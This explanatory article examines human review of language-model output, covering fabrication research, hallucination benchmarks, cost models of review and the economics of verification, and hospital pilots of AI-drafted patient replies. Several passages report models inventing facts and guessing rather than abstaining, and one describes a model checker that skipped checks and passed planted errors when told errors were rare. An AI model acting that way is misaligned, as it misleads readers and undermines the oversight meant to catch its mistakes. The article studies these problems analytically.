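# Human review as a limit on using language model output, and what happens when output is published unreviewed

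## What does it mean to publish a language model's output unreviewed?

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of fifteen books, ten of which did not exist. A freelance writer had produced the list with a chatbot, and nobody checked the titles before the supplement went to press.

A language model is a program that continues a text by computing how likely each possible next word is, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, coding assistants and the systems that answer customers' emails all run on such models. These models produce in seconds what a person would need an hour to write, so somebody has to decide whether to spend time reading the output before other people see it.

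Model output is a *draft* until it is released. *Review* means that a person with the authority to change or stop a draft reads it before release. Clicking "approve" without reading is not review, and neither is proofreading every line without the power to stop publication. A check by a second model doesn't count either, however well it works. *Unreviewed release* covers everything that reaches its audience without review, whether by design, neglect or lack of time. Whether output has been released depends on its intended audience. An answer that a student reads in a chat window for her own use has already reached its audience, but the same answer is still a draft when a journalist reads it before publication.

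A *fabrication* is a false statement, quote or source that a model invents and presents as real. Most of the literature calls this a hallucination. The *error cost* is the loss, in money or harm, from releasing one wrong output. The total loss is the error cost multiplied by the number of errors. If a company sends 10,000 messages and 1% are wrong, its 100 errors cost $100 in total at a dollar each, which it can easily absorb, or $10 million at $100,000 each, which it may not survive.

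### Why fluent text can be false

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that statements in this text are not labeled true or false. The model is trained on examples of fluent language and learns to produce more of it. Errors in spelling and matching brackets disappear as models grow because these follow consistent patterns, but a person's birthday follows no pattern. If the training text does not establish the date, the model still produces one in the right format, because that is a likely continuation.

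In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (the real date is in autumn). They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

The paper turns the intuition into a bound. Divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and an error set E, and imagine a sorting test in which half the items are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test: count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

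error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate on the sorting test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and is usually small after pretraining. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Nobody can sort right from wrong for dates that never appeared in training, so the sorting error is large and the generation error has to be large too. A related result gives a number: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should fabricate on at least 20% of birthdays. All of this holds even if the training text contains no errors.

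A model could still avoid fabricating by declining to answer, and developers do train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce fabrication. Kalai and colleagues blame the limited success of this training on how tests are scored. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. OpenAI's figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show that the older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini but made nearly three times as many errors. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and almost never abstained, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer the other 52%.

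Researchers disagree on whether fabrication can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. OpenAI replies that fabrication is not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, and that includes "I don't know". The difference between abstaining and fabricating still matters to anyone deciding whether to publish a draft, since an abstention is easy to see and a fabrication usually isn't.

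### False content, omissions and leftover chatbot text

A fabricated book title is spelled correctly, has a plausible author and reads like the real titles around it, so a reviewer has to look for the book to find out that it doesn't exist. Some false content is easier to catch because it contradicts something the reviewer already has. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and a reviewer can count the letters to see that the answer is 1. A reviewer who knows the subject will also catch some errors at a glance. But to check a quotation, a court decision or a drug dose, the reviewer generally has to go back to the source.

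Omissions can be harder to catch than false statements because there is no false sentence to check. Every line in a summary of a patient's notes may be true even if the summary leaves out an allergy. To find the omission, the reviewer must read the notes and look for what is missing, which is close to writing the summary again. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore advises developers whose software summarises notes to give the human reviewer easy access to the originals. Newer models do not always omit less. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, scored 14 points below its predecessor on one question-answering test for coding agents, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) attributes the drop to answers that leave out key facts more often.

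Leftover chatbot text is text in a published article that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as an offer to make the article shorter. Anyone who reads that passage will notice the error without checking a source, so when it appears in print, very probably nobody read the passage before publication. A published fabrication is weaker evidence of this, because an editor could have read every word without looking anything up, or could have trusted the model too readily (a tendency known as automation bias).

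### Who looks, and when

Organisations that use model output handle human review in roughly four ways. In the strictest, a person approves every item, as when a doctor reads each model-drafted reply before it goes to the patient.

It is cheaper to have a person check a sample, say 50 of the day's 1,000 replies. If the check happens after the replies are sent, all 1,000 were released unreviewed, and if it happens before, 950 still go out unread. The sample gives the organisation a rough estimate of how often the system errs. Even if none of the 50 replies contains a mistake, the error rate could still be about 6%.

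In other cases, a person reviews the output only after someone complains. OpenAI advises developers to give users a way to report problems and to have a human monitor the reports. This works for errors that readers can recognise. They may report leftover chatbot text within an hour, but an invented source can go unnoticed until someone tries to find it. A customer who never learns that a reply omitted her right to a refund won't complain about it.

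Some systems publish output that nobody has reviewed. This can be a sensible choice where errors do almost no harm. It can also happen when a system required review until there were more drafts than the reviewers could read.

### How often current models get facts wrong

The most recent comparison of leading models comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Its benchmark consists of factual questions in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. The firm's *AA-Omniscience* describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions. In October 2026 the firm dropped those that had become too easy. In fall 2026, models released within weeks of one another got very different results.

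| Model | Effort setting | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high | 4% |

The Claude figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, which include wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is therefore a share of the responses it did not get right, not of all its answers. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not have the answer, so a model with a high rate may still guess rarely if it has most of the answers.

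The firm also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If that score is simply the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, one can calculate the share of all questions that a model got wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, with 48, got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Claude answered more questions correctly, but a reader of its drafts would also meet more false answers, since roughly one in five of its definite answers were wrong, against one in fourteen for Gemini. A comparable estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra requires an assumption about its accuracy. If it got 68% right, the best accuracy listed on the benchmark's page, its rate of guessing would make it wrong on about 19% of all questions.

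These questions test recall and were chosen because models still miss them. Ordinary drafts should contain a smaller share of false statements, particularly where the model can look things up. Models are also improving. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

Other tests calculate their rates over all answers, which gives figures closer to what a reader encounters. The AI company Oumi checked the answers that Google's AI Overviews gave to 4,326 searches. According to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), 85% were accurate in October 2025, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. About one answer in eleven was still wrong, even though the model had search results to draw on. Google has upgraded the model again since.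 The European Broadcasting Union found a much higher error rate when it tested AI assistants in 2025. Voronoi, a data-graphics site, reports that the assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases examined. That figure is little help in estimating how often a current model fabricates, because misrepresentation includes more than invented facts and the assistants ran on older models.

### Galactica and OpenAI's early rules

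In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta put online a demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science that it promoted as able to summarise academic literature and write encyclopedia articles. Anyone could type a request, and no person reviewed the output before the reader saw it, though a notice warned that it might be unreliable. Galactica's fabrications led to an early public dispute. In one case it cited a nonexistent paper and attributed it to a real researcher in the field. Meta took the demonstration down on 17 November, after three days. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduces the team's public statement, which thanked people for their feedback and gave no reason for the removal.

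A year later Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, explained the withdrawal in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). She said Meta wanted to make sure that people "were not misled into using it". She thought Galactica fabricated less than other models of the time. The problem, in her view, was that the public treated a research project as a product for writing papers. She may well be right about the public's expectations, since ChatGPT had the same weakness and stayed up. The developers' paper, *Galactica* (2022), stresses that they trained the model on a highly curated scientific corpus, but by Kalai and colleagues' later argument, even a flawless corpus would not have prevented fabrication.

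OpenAI had begun more cautiously. When it opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, it examined every proposed application before letting it go live, and it listed "systems design that keeps a human in the loop" among the features that made an application safer. Approving an application did not mean that anyone at OpenAI read the text it produced. GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). At 240 words a minute, reading all of it would have taken about 39,000 people working eight-hour days. OpenAI instead required developers to build in safeguards, and human involvement was one option, along with others such as rate limits and user testing.

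The rule was stricter for people who published the text under their own names. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* required them to "manually review each generation before sharing", to disclose the model's role and to accept that a human bears ultimate responsibility for the content. It also supplied a sentence for authors to print, stating that they had reviewed, edited and revised the model's language. In a developer forum thread, *Discrepency on Usage Guidelines*, a user asked why the rules allowed help with articles but not with video scripts. The reply was that script writing was also allowed, with a human in the loop.

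The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) records that from 25 October 2022 developers who complied with the policies no longer had to wait for OpenAI to approve their applications, and that from 9 November they no longer had to register them. OpenAI would monitor for violations instead. It released ChatGPT three weeks later. The 2025 policies still forbid automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas such as medicine, law, credit and employment. For everything else, OpenAI's current guidance recommends that a human review outputs before use "wherever possible", and developers have to judge when it is possible.

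## When does checking a draft cost more than the draft saves?

A company that has a model-written draft can release it unreviewed, pay somebody to review it, or set it aside and pay somebody to write the text by hand. The cheapest choice depends on five quantities:

- w, the cost of writing the item by hand
- r, the cost of reviewing a draft
- p, the chance that a draft is wrong
- L, the error cost
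- d, the catch rate, which is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer notices and corrects

A draft costs next to nothing to generate, so the comparison leaves that cost out. Suppose also, for now, that handwritten text is never wrong and that fixing an error takes no time once the reviewer has spotted it. The expected cost of one item is then

- pL for unreviewed release
- r + (1 − d)pL for reviewed release
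- w for writing by hand

Errors still have a cost after review, because the reviewer misses a share 1 − d of the wrong drafts. Reviewing a draft is better than releasing it unreviewed when dpL, the expected cost of the errors the reviewer catches, is greater than r, the cost of reading the draft.

### A worked example

Suppose a letter costs $4 to write and $3 to review, and 5% of drafts are wrong. The table gives the expected cost per letter for three possible costs of an error, with a reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong drafts and with one who catches 35%.

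| Error cost | Unreviewed | Reviewed, d = 0.8 | Reviewed, d = 0.35 | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $2.00 | $3.40 | $4.30 | $4.00 |
| $90 | $4.50 | $3.90 | $5.93 | $4.00 |
| $200 | $10.00 | $5.00 | $9.50 | $4.00 |

With the better reviewer, releasing drafts unreviewed is cheapest when an error costs less than $75, review is cheapest between $75 and $100, and writing by hand is cheapest above $100. Between $75 and $100, review saves at most 20 cents a letter over the next cheapest option. With the weaker reviewer, review is never the cheapest option, because it beats unreviewed release only when an error costs more than about $171 and beats writing by hand only when an error costs less than about $31.

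Review is most likely to be the cheapest option at the error cost where unreviewed release and writing by hand cost the same, so that pL = w. Substituting w for pL in the formula for reviewed release shows that review is cheapest there only if r < dw. So if reading costs 75% as much as writing, as it does for these letters, the reviewer has to catch more than 75% of the wrong drafts. This condition doesn't depend on the error rate p, so a more accurate model, with 1% of drafts wrong, only changes the range of error costs in which the better reviewer saves money, to between $375 and $500.

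Longer work usually has a more favourable ratio. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected professional tasks from 44 occupations and had experts compare the models' work with other experts' work. On average, doing a task by hand took 404 minutes and cost $361, while assessing a model's version took 109 minutes and cost $86. At that ratio, review can pay even if the reviewer catches only a quarter of the wrong drafts. (The 109 minutes are a rough stand-in for review time, since the graders were ranking pieces of work against each other and not clearing one for release.)

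But reviewing and correcting drafts on such tasks takes a lot of time. GPT-5, a 2025 model, produced its drafts about 90 times faster than the experts, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that an expert would review every draft and redo the other 61% from scratch. On average, each task would then take about 4.5 minutes of generation, 109 of review and 246 of rewriting. The total is 360 minutes instead of the 404 the expert would need alone, which reduces the speedup from 90-fold to 1.12-fold. With the older GPT-4o, whose drafts graders preferred only 12.5% of the time, the same procedure would have taken longer than doing the work by hand.

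Today's models fail less often, so rewriting should take less time now, but someone still has to review each draft. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that even if no draft needed repair, reading each one would take 109 minutes and limit the speedup to 3.56-fold. To exceed that limit, a firm has to speed up the reading or leave some of the text unread.

### People make mistakes too

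The comparison so far has favored writing by hand because it assumed handwritten text has no errors. Suppose instead that 1% of handwritten letters are wrong. Writing by hand then costs $4 + 0.01L. If 5% of drafts are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of those errors, 1% of drafts are still wrong after review, so reviewed release costs $3 + 0.01L. Reviewed release is now a dollar cheaper than writing by hand at every error cost, including the very high ones where writing by hand used to be cheaper. Unreviewed release is still cheapest when an error costs less than $75.

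This depends heavily on the catch rate. If reviewers catch 75% of errors instead of 80%, review costs more than writing by hand once an error costs more than $400. If they catch 35%, review is again never the cheapest choice.

An organisation is right to hold back a planned use of a language model when checking a draft takes nearly as much work as writing one and reviewers miss too many errors, because the draft then saves nothing. But a plan can also stall because the organisation has wrongly compared reviewed drafts with the work of a flawless employee. To tell which has happened, it would need to know how often its own staff make mistakes.

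Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured where such projects fail. He ran six document tasks that regulated financial firms do every day, such as extracting the terms of a fund or checking that balances reconcile, on four models with three set-ups each. Of the 72 combinations, 57 could pass a demonstration, meaning one fully correct run on one case. Only 32 met his standard for production, which required 99% accuracy over all cases and repeats, the same answer each time, citations that really occur in the source, and stated confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. Of the 25 combinations that passed the demonstration but not the production standard, 22 failed at least partly on accuracy, so the work of checking doesn't fully explain the failures. Ahuja based the standard on practitioners' judgement, not a measured human error rate. If clerks get more than 1% of these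 items wrong, some systems that fail the standard would do better than the clerks.

Ahuja also estimated how much of the output a person would have to inspect to keep the remaining errors to 1% of items. When the model only did the task, the reviewer had to inspect all of it, because they couldn't tell which parts were safe to skip. When the model also had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and the 1% limit held on new cases in 17 of 20 combinations. For the letters, a similar saving would cut r from $3 to about $1.50. Review could then be worth its cost at a catch rate of roughly 37% instead of 75%, but that rate must be a share of all errors, including those in the half that nobody reads.

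### How long to look

The cost model treats r and d as fixed, but a reviewer who spends longer on a draft will usually catch more. Lijo lets the reviewer choose. In his version the chance of having found an error after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each extra minute finds less than the one before, so a sensible reviewer stops when another minute costs more than it is expected to save. At that point the chance that the draft still contains an error is

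κ / (c − R)

where c is the time lost to an error that gets out and R is the time needed to repair one that the reviewer finds. If errors take 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with after release, this comes to 0.85%.

That expression does not include the model's accuracy. A reviewer who follows the rule spends about 12 minutes on a draft with a 10% chance of being wrong and under a minute on one with a 1% chance, and the released error rate is 0.85% either way. Better models therefore make reviewed work faster but no more accurate, until they err less than 0.85% of the time and checking is no longer worthwhile. The exact result depends on the assumed search curve. Lijo finds that with other curves the released error rate changes as models improve.

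A reviewer who misjudges the model's error rate does much worse. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer believes that only 1% are. She saves about 12 minutes a draft but lets through ten times as many errors, and dealing with them turns the saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Anyone who measures only her working time will conclude that she has become more productive.

Lijo's experiment reproduced this pattern with a model (claude-sonnet-5-5) as the checker instead of a person. The model checked short financial briefs with nine figures each, and 30% of the briefs contained a planted error. It let no wrong figure through when it was told the true error rate. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of the briefs.

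An earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues provides some evidence on people. It gave consultants GPT-4 for a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants without the model took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had the model and some instruction in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo calculates that the time saved was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct, and he doubts many clients would agree to that. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have seen little reason to be careful in an experiment. The published data can't separate these explanations.

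### When the reviewers run out of hours

Even where review is the cheapest choice for each item, a company may not have enough people to do it. Reading a thousand drafts a day at three minutes each takes 50 hours, which is more than six people can do in eight-hour days. Three reviewers have 24 hours between them and can read 480 drafts. If the price of a draft falls from a cent to a tenth of a cent and the company generates 10,000 a day, those reviewers can still read only 480, and the backlog grows faster.

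The company can let the other 520 drafts wait, release them unreviewed, or ask the reviewers to hurry. If they reviewed all 1,000, they would have 86 seconds for each, and the catch rate would presumably fall. A queue also raises the cost of review, because the three minutes spent on one letter can't be spent on the next. If the next letter is valuable, r is more than the reviewer's wage.

Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, considers institutions that must review whatever people submit, such as patent offices, courts and journals. If the reviewing work grows by 30% a year and the staff otherwise stays the same size, doubling the staff gives an institution another 2.6 years before it is overwhelmed. Even a permanent 95% cut in the workload gives it only 11.4 more years. Slowing the growth helps far more, so Naito proposes capping the load that an institution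 admits for review.

The growth rates in these calculations are assumptions, but surges do happen. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. Naito also cites research showing that when patent examiners have less time per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. A company that generates its own letters has an easier problem than a patent office because it can choose to generate fewer letters.

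### Checking part of a long document

A reviewer who can't check every claim in a document may check a few and approve it if those are right. Bańka and Chudziak (2026) work out how much such a check is worth in *More Claims, Less Evidence*.

Take a document with 10 claims, 2 of them false, and a reviewer who checks 5 at random. The first false claim has 5 chances in 10 of being among the unchecked ones. If it is, 4 of the remaining 9 claims are also unchecked, so the second false claim escapes with probability 4/9. The bad document passes with probability 5/10 × 4/9, or about 0.22. For a document with n claims, f of them false, and b checks, the general formula is

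chance that a bad document passes = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways of choosing b claims out of n. If the document grows to 80 claims and still has 2 false ones, the same 5 checks miss both with probability 75/80 × 74/79, or about 0.88.

Anyone relying on a document that passed review also needs to know how likely it is to be free of false claims. Bańka and Chudziak call this probability the *predictive value of pass*. Suppose 100 documents are good and 100 are bad. With 10 claims each, all the good documents pass and so do about 22 of the bad ones, so a document that passed has a 100/122, or 82%, chance of being good. With 80 claims each, 88 bad documents pass and the chance falls to 100/188, or 53%, compared with 50% before any checking.

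Simulations gave almost exactly these numbers. Bańka and Chudziak assembled documents from a public collection of statements labelled as supported or unsupported, and ran the five-claim check on them many times. As documents with two false claims grew from 10 claims to 80, their pass rate rose from 0.220 to 0.880, and the predictive value of a pass fell from 0.820 to 0.532. The share of all documents that passed rose from 61% to 94%, so a manager who watched only that share would think quality had improved. The close match is expected, because the simulation and the formula both assume that claims are drawn at random and that the labels are correct.

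The result rests on three assumptions: the reviewer picks claims at random, never misjudges a claim she checks, and treats all claims as equally important. A real reviewer would check drug doses and quotations first, which would make her review more valuable than the result suggests. But she would also miss some errors in the claims she checked, which would make it less valuable.

The fall in predictive value also depends on the number of false claims. If a fifth of the claims are false at every length, the value falls only from 0.819 to 0.761 as documents get longer, because a long document then contains many errors to find. The steep fall occurs when documents contain few errors, as those from a good model probably do. Bańka and Chudziak also assume that half of the documents are good whatever their length, which favors long documents. If each claim independently had a 1% chance of being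 false, 90% of the 10-claim documents would have no false claims, but only 45% of the 80-claim ones would.

In the cost model, a rule such as "check five facts in every report" catches a smaller share of bad documents as reports get longer. Five checks catch 78% of the bad 10-claim documents but only 12% of the bad 80-claim ones, if finding one false claim prompts the reviewer to check the rest. With r = $3 and p = 0.05, those checks are worth paying for when an error costs more than about $77 in the short document or about $490 in the long one. To keep the predictive value at 0.8, the reviewer has to check 5 claims out of 10 or 40 out of 80. To keep it at 0.9, she has to check 7 or 53.

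### Delay or unreviewed release?

In the worked example, a company facing a high error cost goes back to writing by hand. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that firms will instead release the output unchecked when automation is cheap and checking is expensive.

Their theory gives every task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes for a mistake to appear, divided by the checker's experience. A programming error may appear in milliseconds and a bad investment only after years. Firms automate a task when a machine does it for less than the human wage, and verify the result only if the cost of verifying fits a fixed budget. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify make up what the paper calls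 the "Runaway Risk Zone". As computing gets cheaper, more tasks move into this zone. The supply of experienced checkers may shrink at the same time, because people learn to check by doing the junior work that machines take over.

Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm may still release unreviewed output in the risk zone because it keeps the savings while other people bear much of the loss. In the letters example, when an error costs $90, review is the cheapest choice at $3.90, compared with $4.00 for writing by hand and $4.50 for unreviewed release. Suppose the company bears only $20 of the $90 and its customers bear the rest. Its own expected costs are then $1.00 for unreviewed release, $3.20 for review and $4.00 for writing by hand. It will release the letters unreviewed, even though that choice has the highest expected cost for the company and its customers combined.

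The same conflict can arise inside an organisation. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker does the checking, but much of the loss from a mistake falls on the employer. She may therefore skip checks that her employer needs, even if she is rational and knows exactly how often the AI is wrong. The paper also shows that a small change in skill can change which option is best. For the letters, if an error costs $90, someone who catches 79% of wrong drafts should review them, while someone who catches 77% should write by hand.

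Catalini told MIT Sloan that "if we do not invest in verification, we're accumulating hidden risk", Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*. The amount of risk depends on how often the unchecked output is wrong, and the theory is weaker on this point. Firms in the model ignore the error rate when deciding whether to verify, although a firm that bore all the losses from its errors would be right to stop reviewing once the rate was low enough. Catalini and colleagues accept that unverified output does no damage if the systems do exactly what people intend, but they assume that systems drift from human intent as the gap between what machines can do and what people can check widens. Much of the paper's pessimism comes from that assumption, which they build into an equation and do not estimate from data.

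The prediction also depends on who bears the cost of errors. A bank that answers to a regulator for every wrong figure bears most of that cost itself, so by the same reasoning it should delay release. A firm whose customers rarely notice errors, or can't prove them, should release. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make firms pay for the damage, which would give more firms the bank's reason to delay.

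They also hope that better tools will make checking fast enough to keep up. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives a reason to doubt that this will be enough. He divides human effort into specifying the task, checking the output, correcting it and breaking the work into pieces, and assumes that each grows in proportion to the number of decisions in the task. Easier checking reduces one of these, but a task with twice as many decisions still needs twice the effort. In his simulations, a more capable AI agent that fixed most of its own errors cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but total effort still rose linearly with the number of decisions. If checking each piece of output takes a fifth of the effort but output grows tenfold, reviewers have twice as much work.

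This supports Catalini and colleagues on the pressure firms will face, but not on how firms will respond. Liang's formula has no option to skip the check, so unchecked work is unfinished and a shortage of checkers slows output. Catalini and colleagues treat the check as optional, so in their account the same shortage leads firms to release work unreviewed. Proportional growth need not lead to slower output or unreviewed release. A company that earns money on every letter can hire reviewers as its business grows, if it can find them at a wage that keeps r low enough.

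Liang says that he assumed the straight line, and calls the sum "essentially bookkeeping". He names two developments that would make that assumption wrong. If a machine can establish that the output is correct, as with software tests or formal proofs, human checking no longer grows with the task. And if an AI system learned enough during a task to need less and less guidance, the human effort would level off. Liang thought the second was more likely to make his model fail, though in March 2026 he knew of no system that learned this way.

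### What generating and fact-checking cost

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of generating misleading news articles with the cost of checking them. Seven models were told to write deliberately misleading articles, which a fact-checking agent, a Claude model with web search, then checked. Generating an article cost 1.45 cents on average and checking it cost 17.86 cents, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for Grok 4.1 Fast, almost entirely because generation costs varied from 0.13 to 4.34 cents. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote the article, and web searches accounted for about two thirds of the total checking cost.

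That fact-checking was automated, so it doesn't count as human review, which costs far more. The GDPval figures imply that GPT-5 produced a piece of work for about 76 cents, while having an expert assess it cost $86, about 113 times as much.

Whether a check is worth paying for depends on how r compares with dpL and with w, not on these large ratios. Generation is so cheap that it hardly affects the choice. If an 18-cent automated check caught 80% of the wrong letters in the worked example, it would pay for itself whenever an error cost more than $4.50.

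## What happened when clinicians had to approve every AI draft?

Since 2023, hospitals have been testing on real patient messages whether reviewing a draft takes less work than writing a reply. A patient writes to her doctor through the hospital's secure online portal. A language model connected to the health record drafts a reply, and a clinician (a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, depending on the message) decides whether to use it. In Stanford's version, GPT-3.5 Turbo first sorted the message into one of four categories, such as medications or test results. GPT-4 then wrote a draft from the message, the note of the last visit and a few facts from the record, such as the patient's allergies. The clinician clicked either "start with draft" or "start blank reply", and nothing went to the patient until the clinician sent it.

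Drafting replies to patient messages looked like an ideal use of a language model. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients sent about two and a half times as many messages during the pandemic as before it, and that the volume has stayed high. According to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, a primary care physician typically spends an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages. The clinician who reviews a draft would otherwise write the reply herself, so the hospital doesn't have to hire a reviewer, and she has the patient's record at hand.

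### Early results from Stanford and San Diego

Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 Stanford clinicians for five weeks in the summer of 2023 and compared their work with an earlier five-week period. A draft counted as used if the clinician clicked "start with draft", even if they changed it afterwards. The average clinician used the draft for 20% of the replies that had one available. Clinicians who wrote many replies tended to use drafts less often, so only about 14% of all replies with an available draft began from one.

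Clinicians took an average of 260 seconds to read a message and send a reply before the pilot and 268 seconds during it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Using a draft may still have saved time, because the average covers all replies and clinicians wrote the large majority of them without a draft. If each used draft had saved 40 seconds, the average clinician would have saved about 6 seconds per reply, too little for a pilot of this size to detect.

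Clinicians did report feeling less burdened and less exhausted by their work. Among the 73 who answered surveys before and after, the average task load score fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4.

A month later, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) published a better-controlled pilot from UC San Diego, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*. They randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to receive drafts either immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who never received any. Across 10,679 replies, physicians with access to drafts spent 21.8% longer reading before they started a reply, and their replies were 17.9% longer. The time they spent writing did not change significantly. These effects amount to only a few seconds per reply.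 The typical physician had been reading for about 26 seconds and writing for 70, so drafts added about 6 seconds of reading and may have saved about 4 seconds of writing.

One patient in San Diego wrote that their knee was better but their elbow hurt. The 103-word AI draft suggested that an x-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept the sentence about the knee, discarded nearly everything else, and explained that an examination should come first because x-rays were unlikely to show much without an acute injury. The physician disagreed with the suggested next step rather than finding a fabrication, and had to read the draft to discover the problem.

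### Did use rise after the first pilots?

Hu and colleagues found 23 studies of drafted replies, but only seven were done using live hospital records. In the three of those that reported how often clinicians used the drafts, the rates were 12%, 17.5% and 20%.

The 12% comes from *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024), which reports a pilot in nine Colorado clinics where staff used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts. Eleven of the 12 nurses surveyed said they could reply more quickly, compared with 20 of 43 physicians and advanced practitioners. English and colleagues suspect that physicians get the harder messages. The software also had no information about which clinic it was writing for. When one patient described a trickle from a nostril, the draft raised the possibility of leaking cerebrospinal fluid, which might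 have been relevant in a neurosurgery clinic but was not in this one.

Use rose from 17.5% in the pilot by Afshar and colleagues to 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses, but clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. Some of the unused drafts may have been usable. In another live evaluation, described by Hu and colleagues, a clinician rated most drafts as usable with minor edits. But a usable draft saves time only if reading and fixing it is faster than typing a two-line answer, and for many messages it probably isn't.

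A Dutch pilot gives a breakdown of where the time goes. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, analysed 919 replies by 100 physicians at a university hospital in Groningen. The physicians started from the draft 58% of the time, far more often than in the American pilots, but in more than half of those cases they kept less than a tenth of it. The table gives median times in seconds. (Medians of the parts don't add up to the median of the whole.)

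| Starting point | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Draft, less than 10% kept | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| Draft, at least 10% kept | 53 | 74 | 153 |

Physicians who kept a good part of the draft wrote faster, but the extra reading cancelled the gain. Those who discarded most of it took longer than colleagues who wrote without one. Based on these medians, a kept draft saved 4 seconds and a discarded one added 14, so the hospital needed more than three kept drafts for each discarded one to break even, but physicians discarded more drafts than they kept. This estimate is rough because the 4-second difference could easily have been due to chance, and physicians may have used drafts for different kinds of messages than those they answered without one.

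The most detailed later evidence comes from New York. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) used the record system's activity logs to follow 75 professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. Use of the drafts averaged 19.4%, and rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its instructions to the model. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, replies that began from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, about 7% less than the 355 seconds for replies written from scratch. Here too, though, the clinicians chose when to use a draft.

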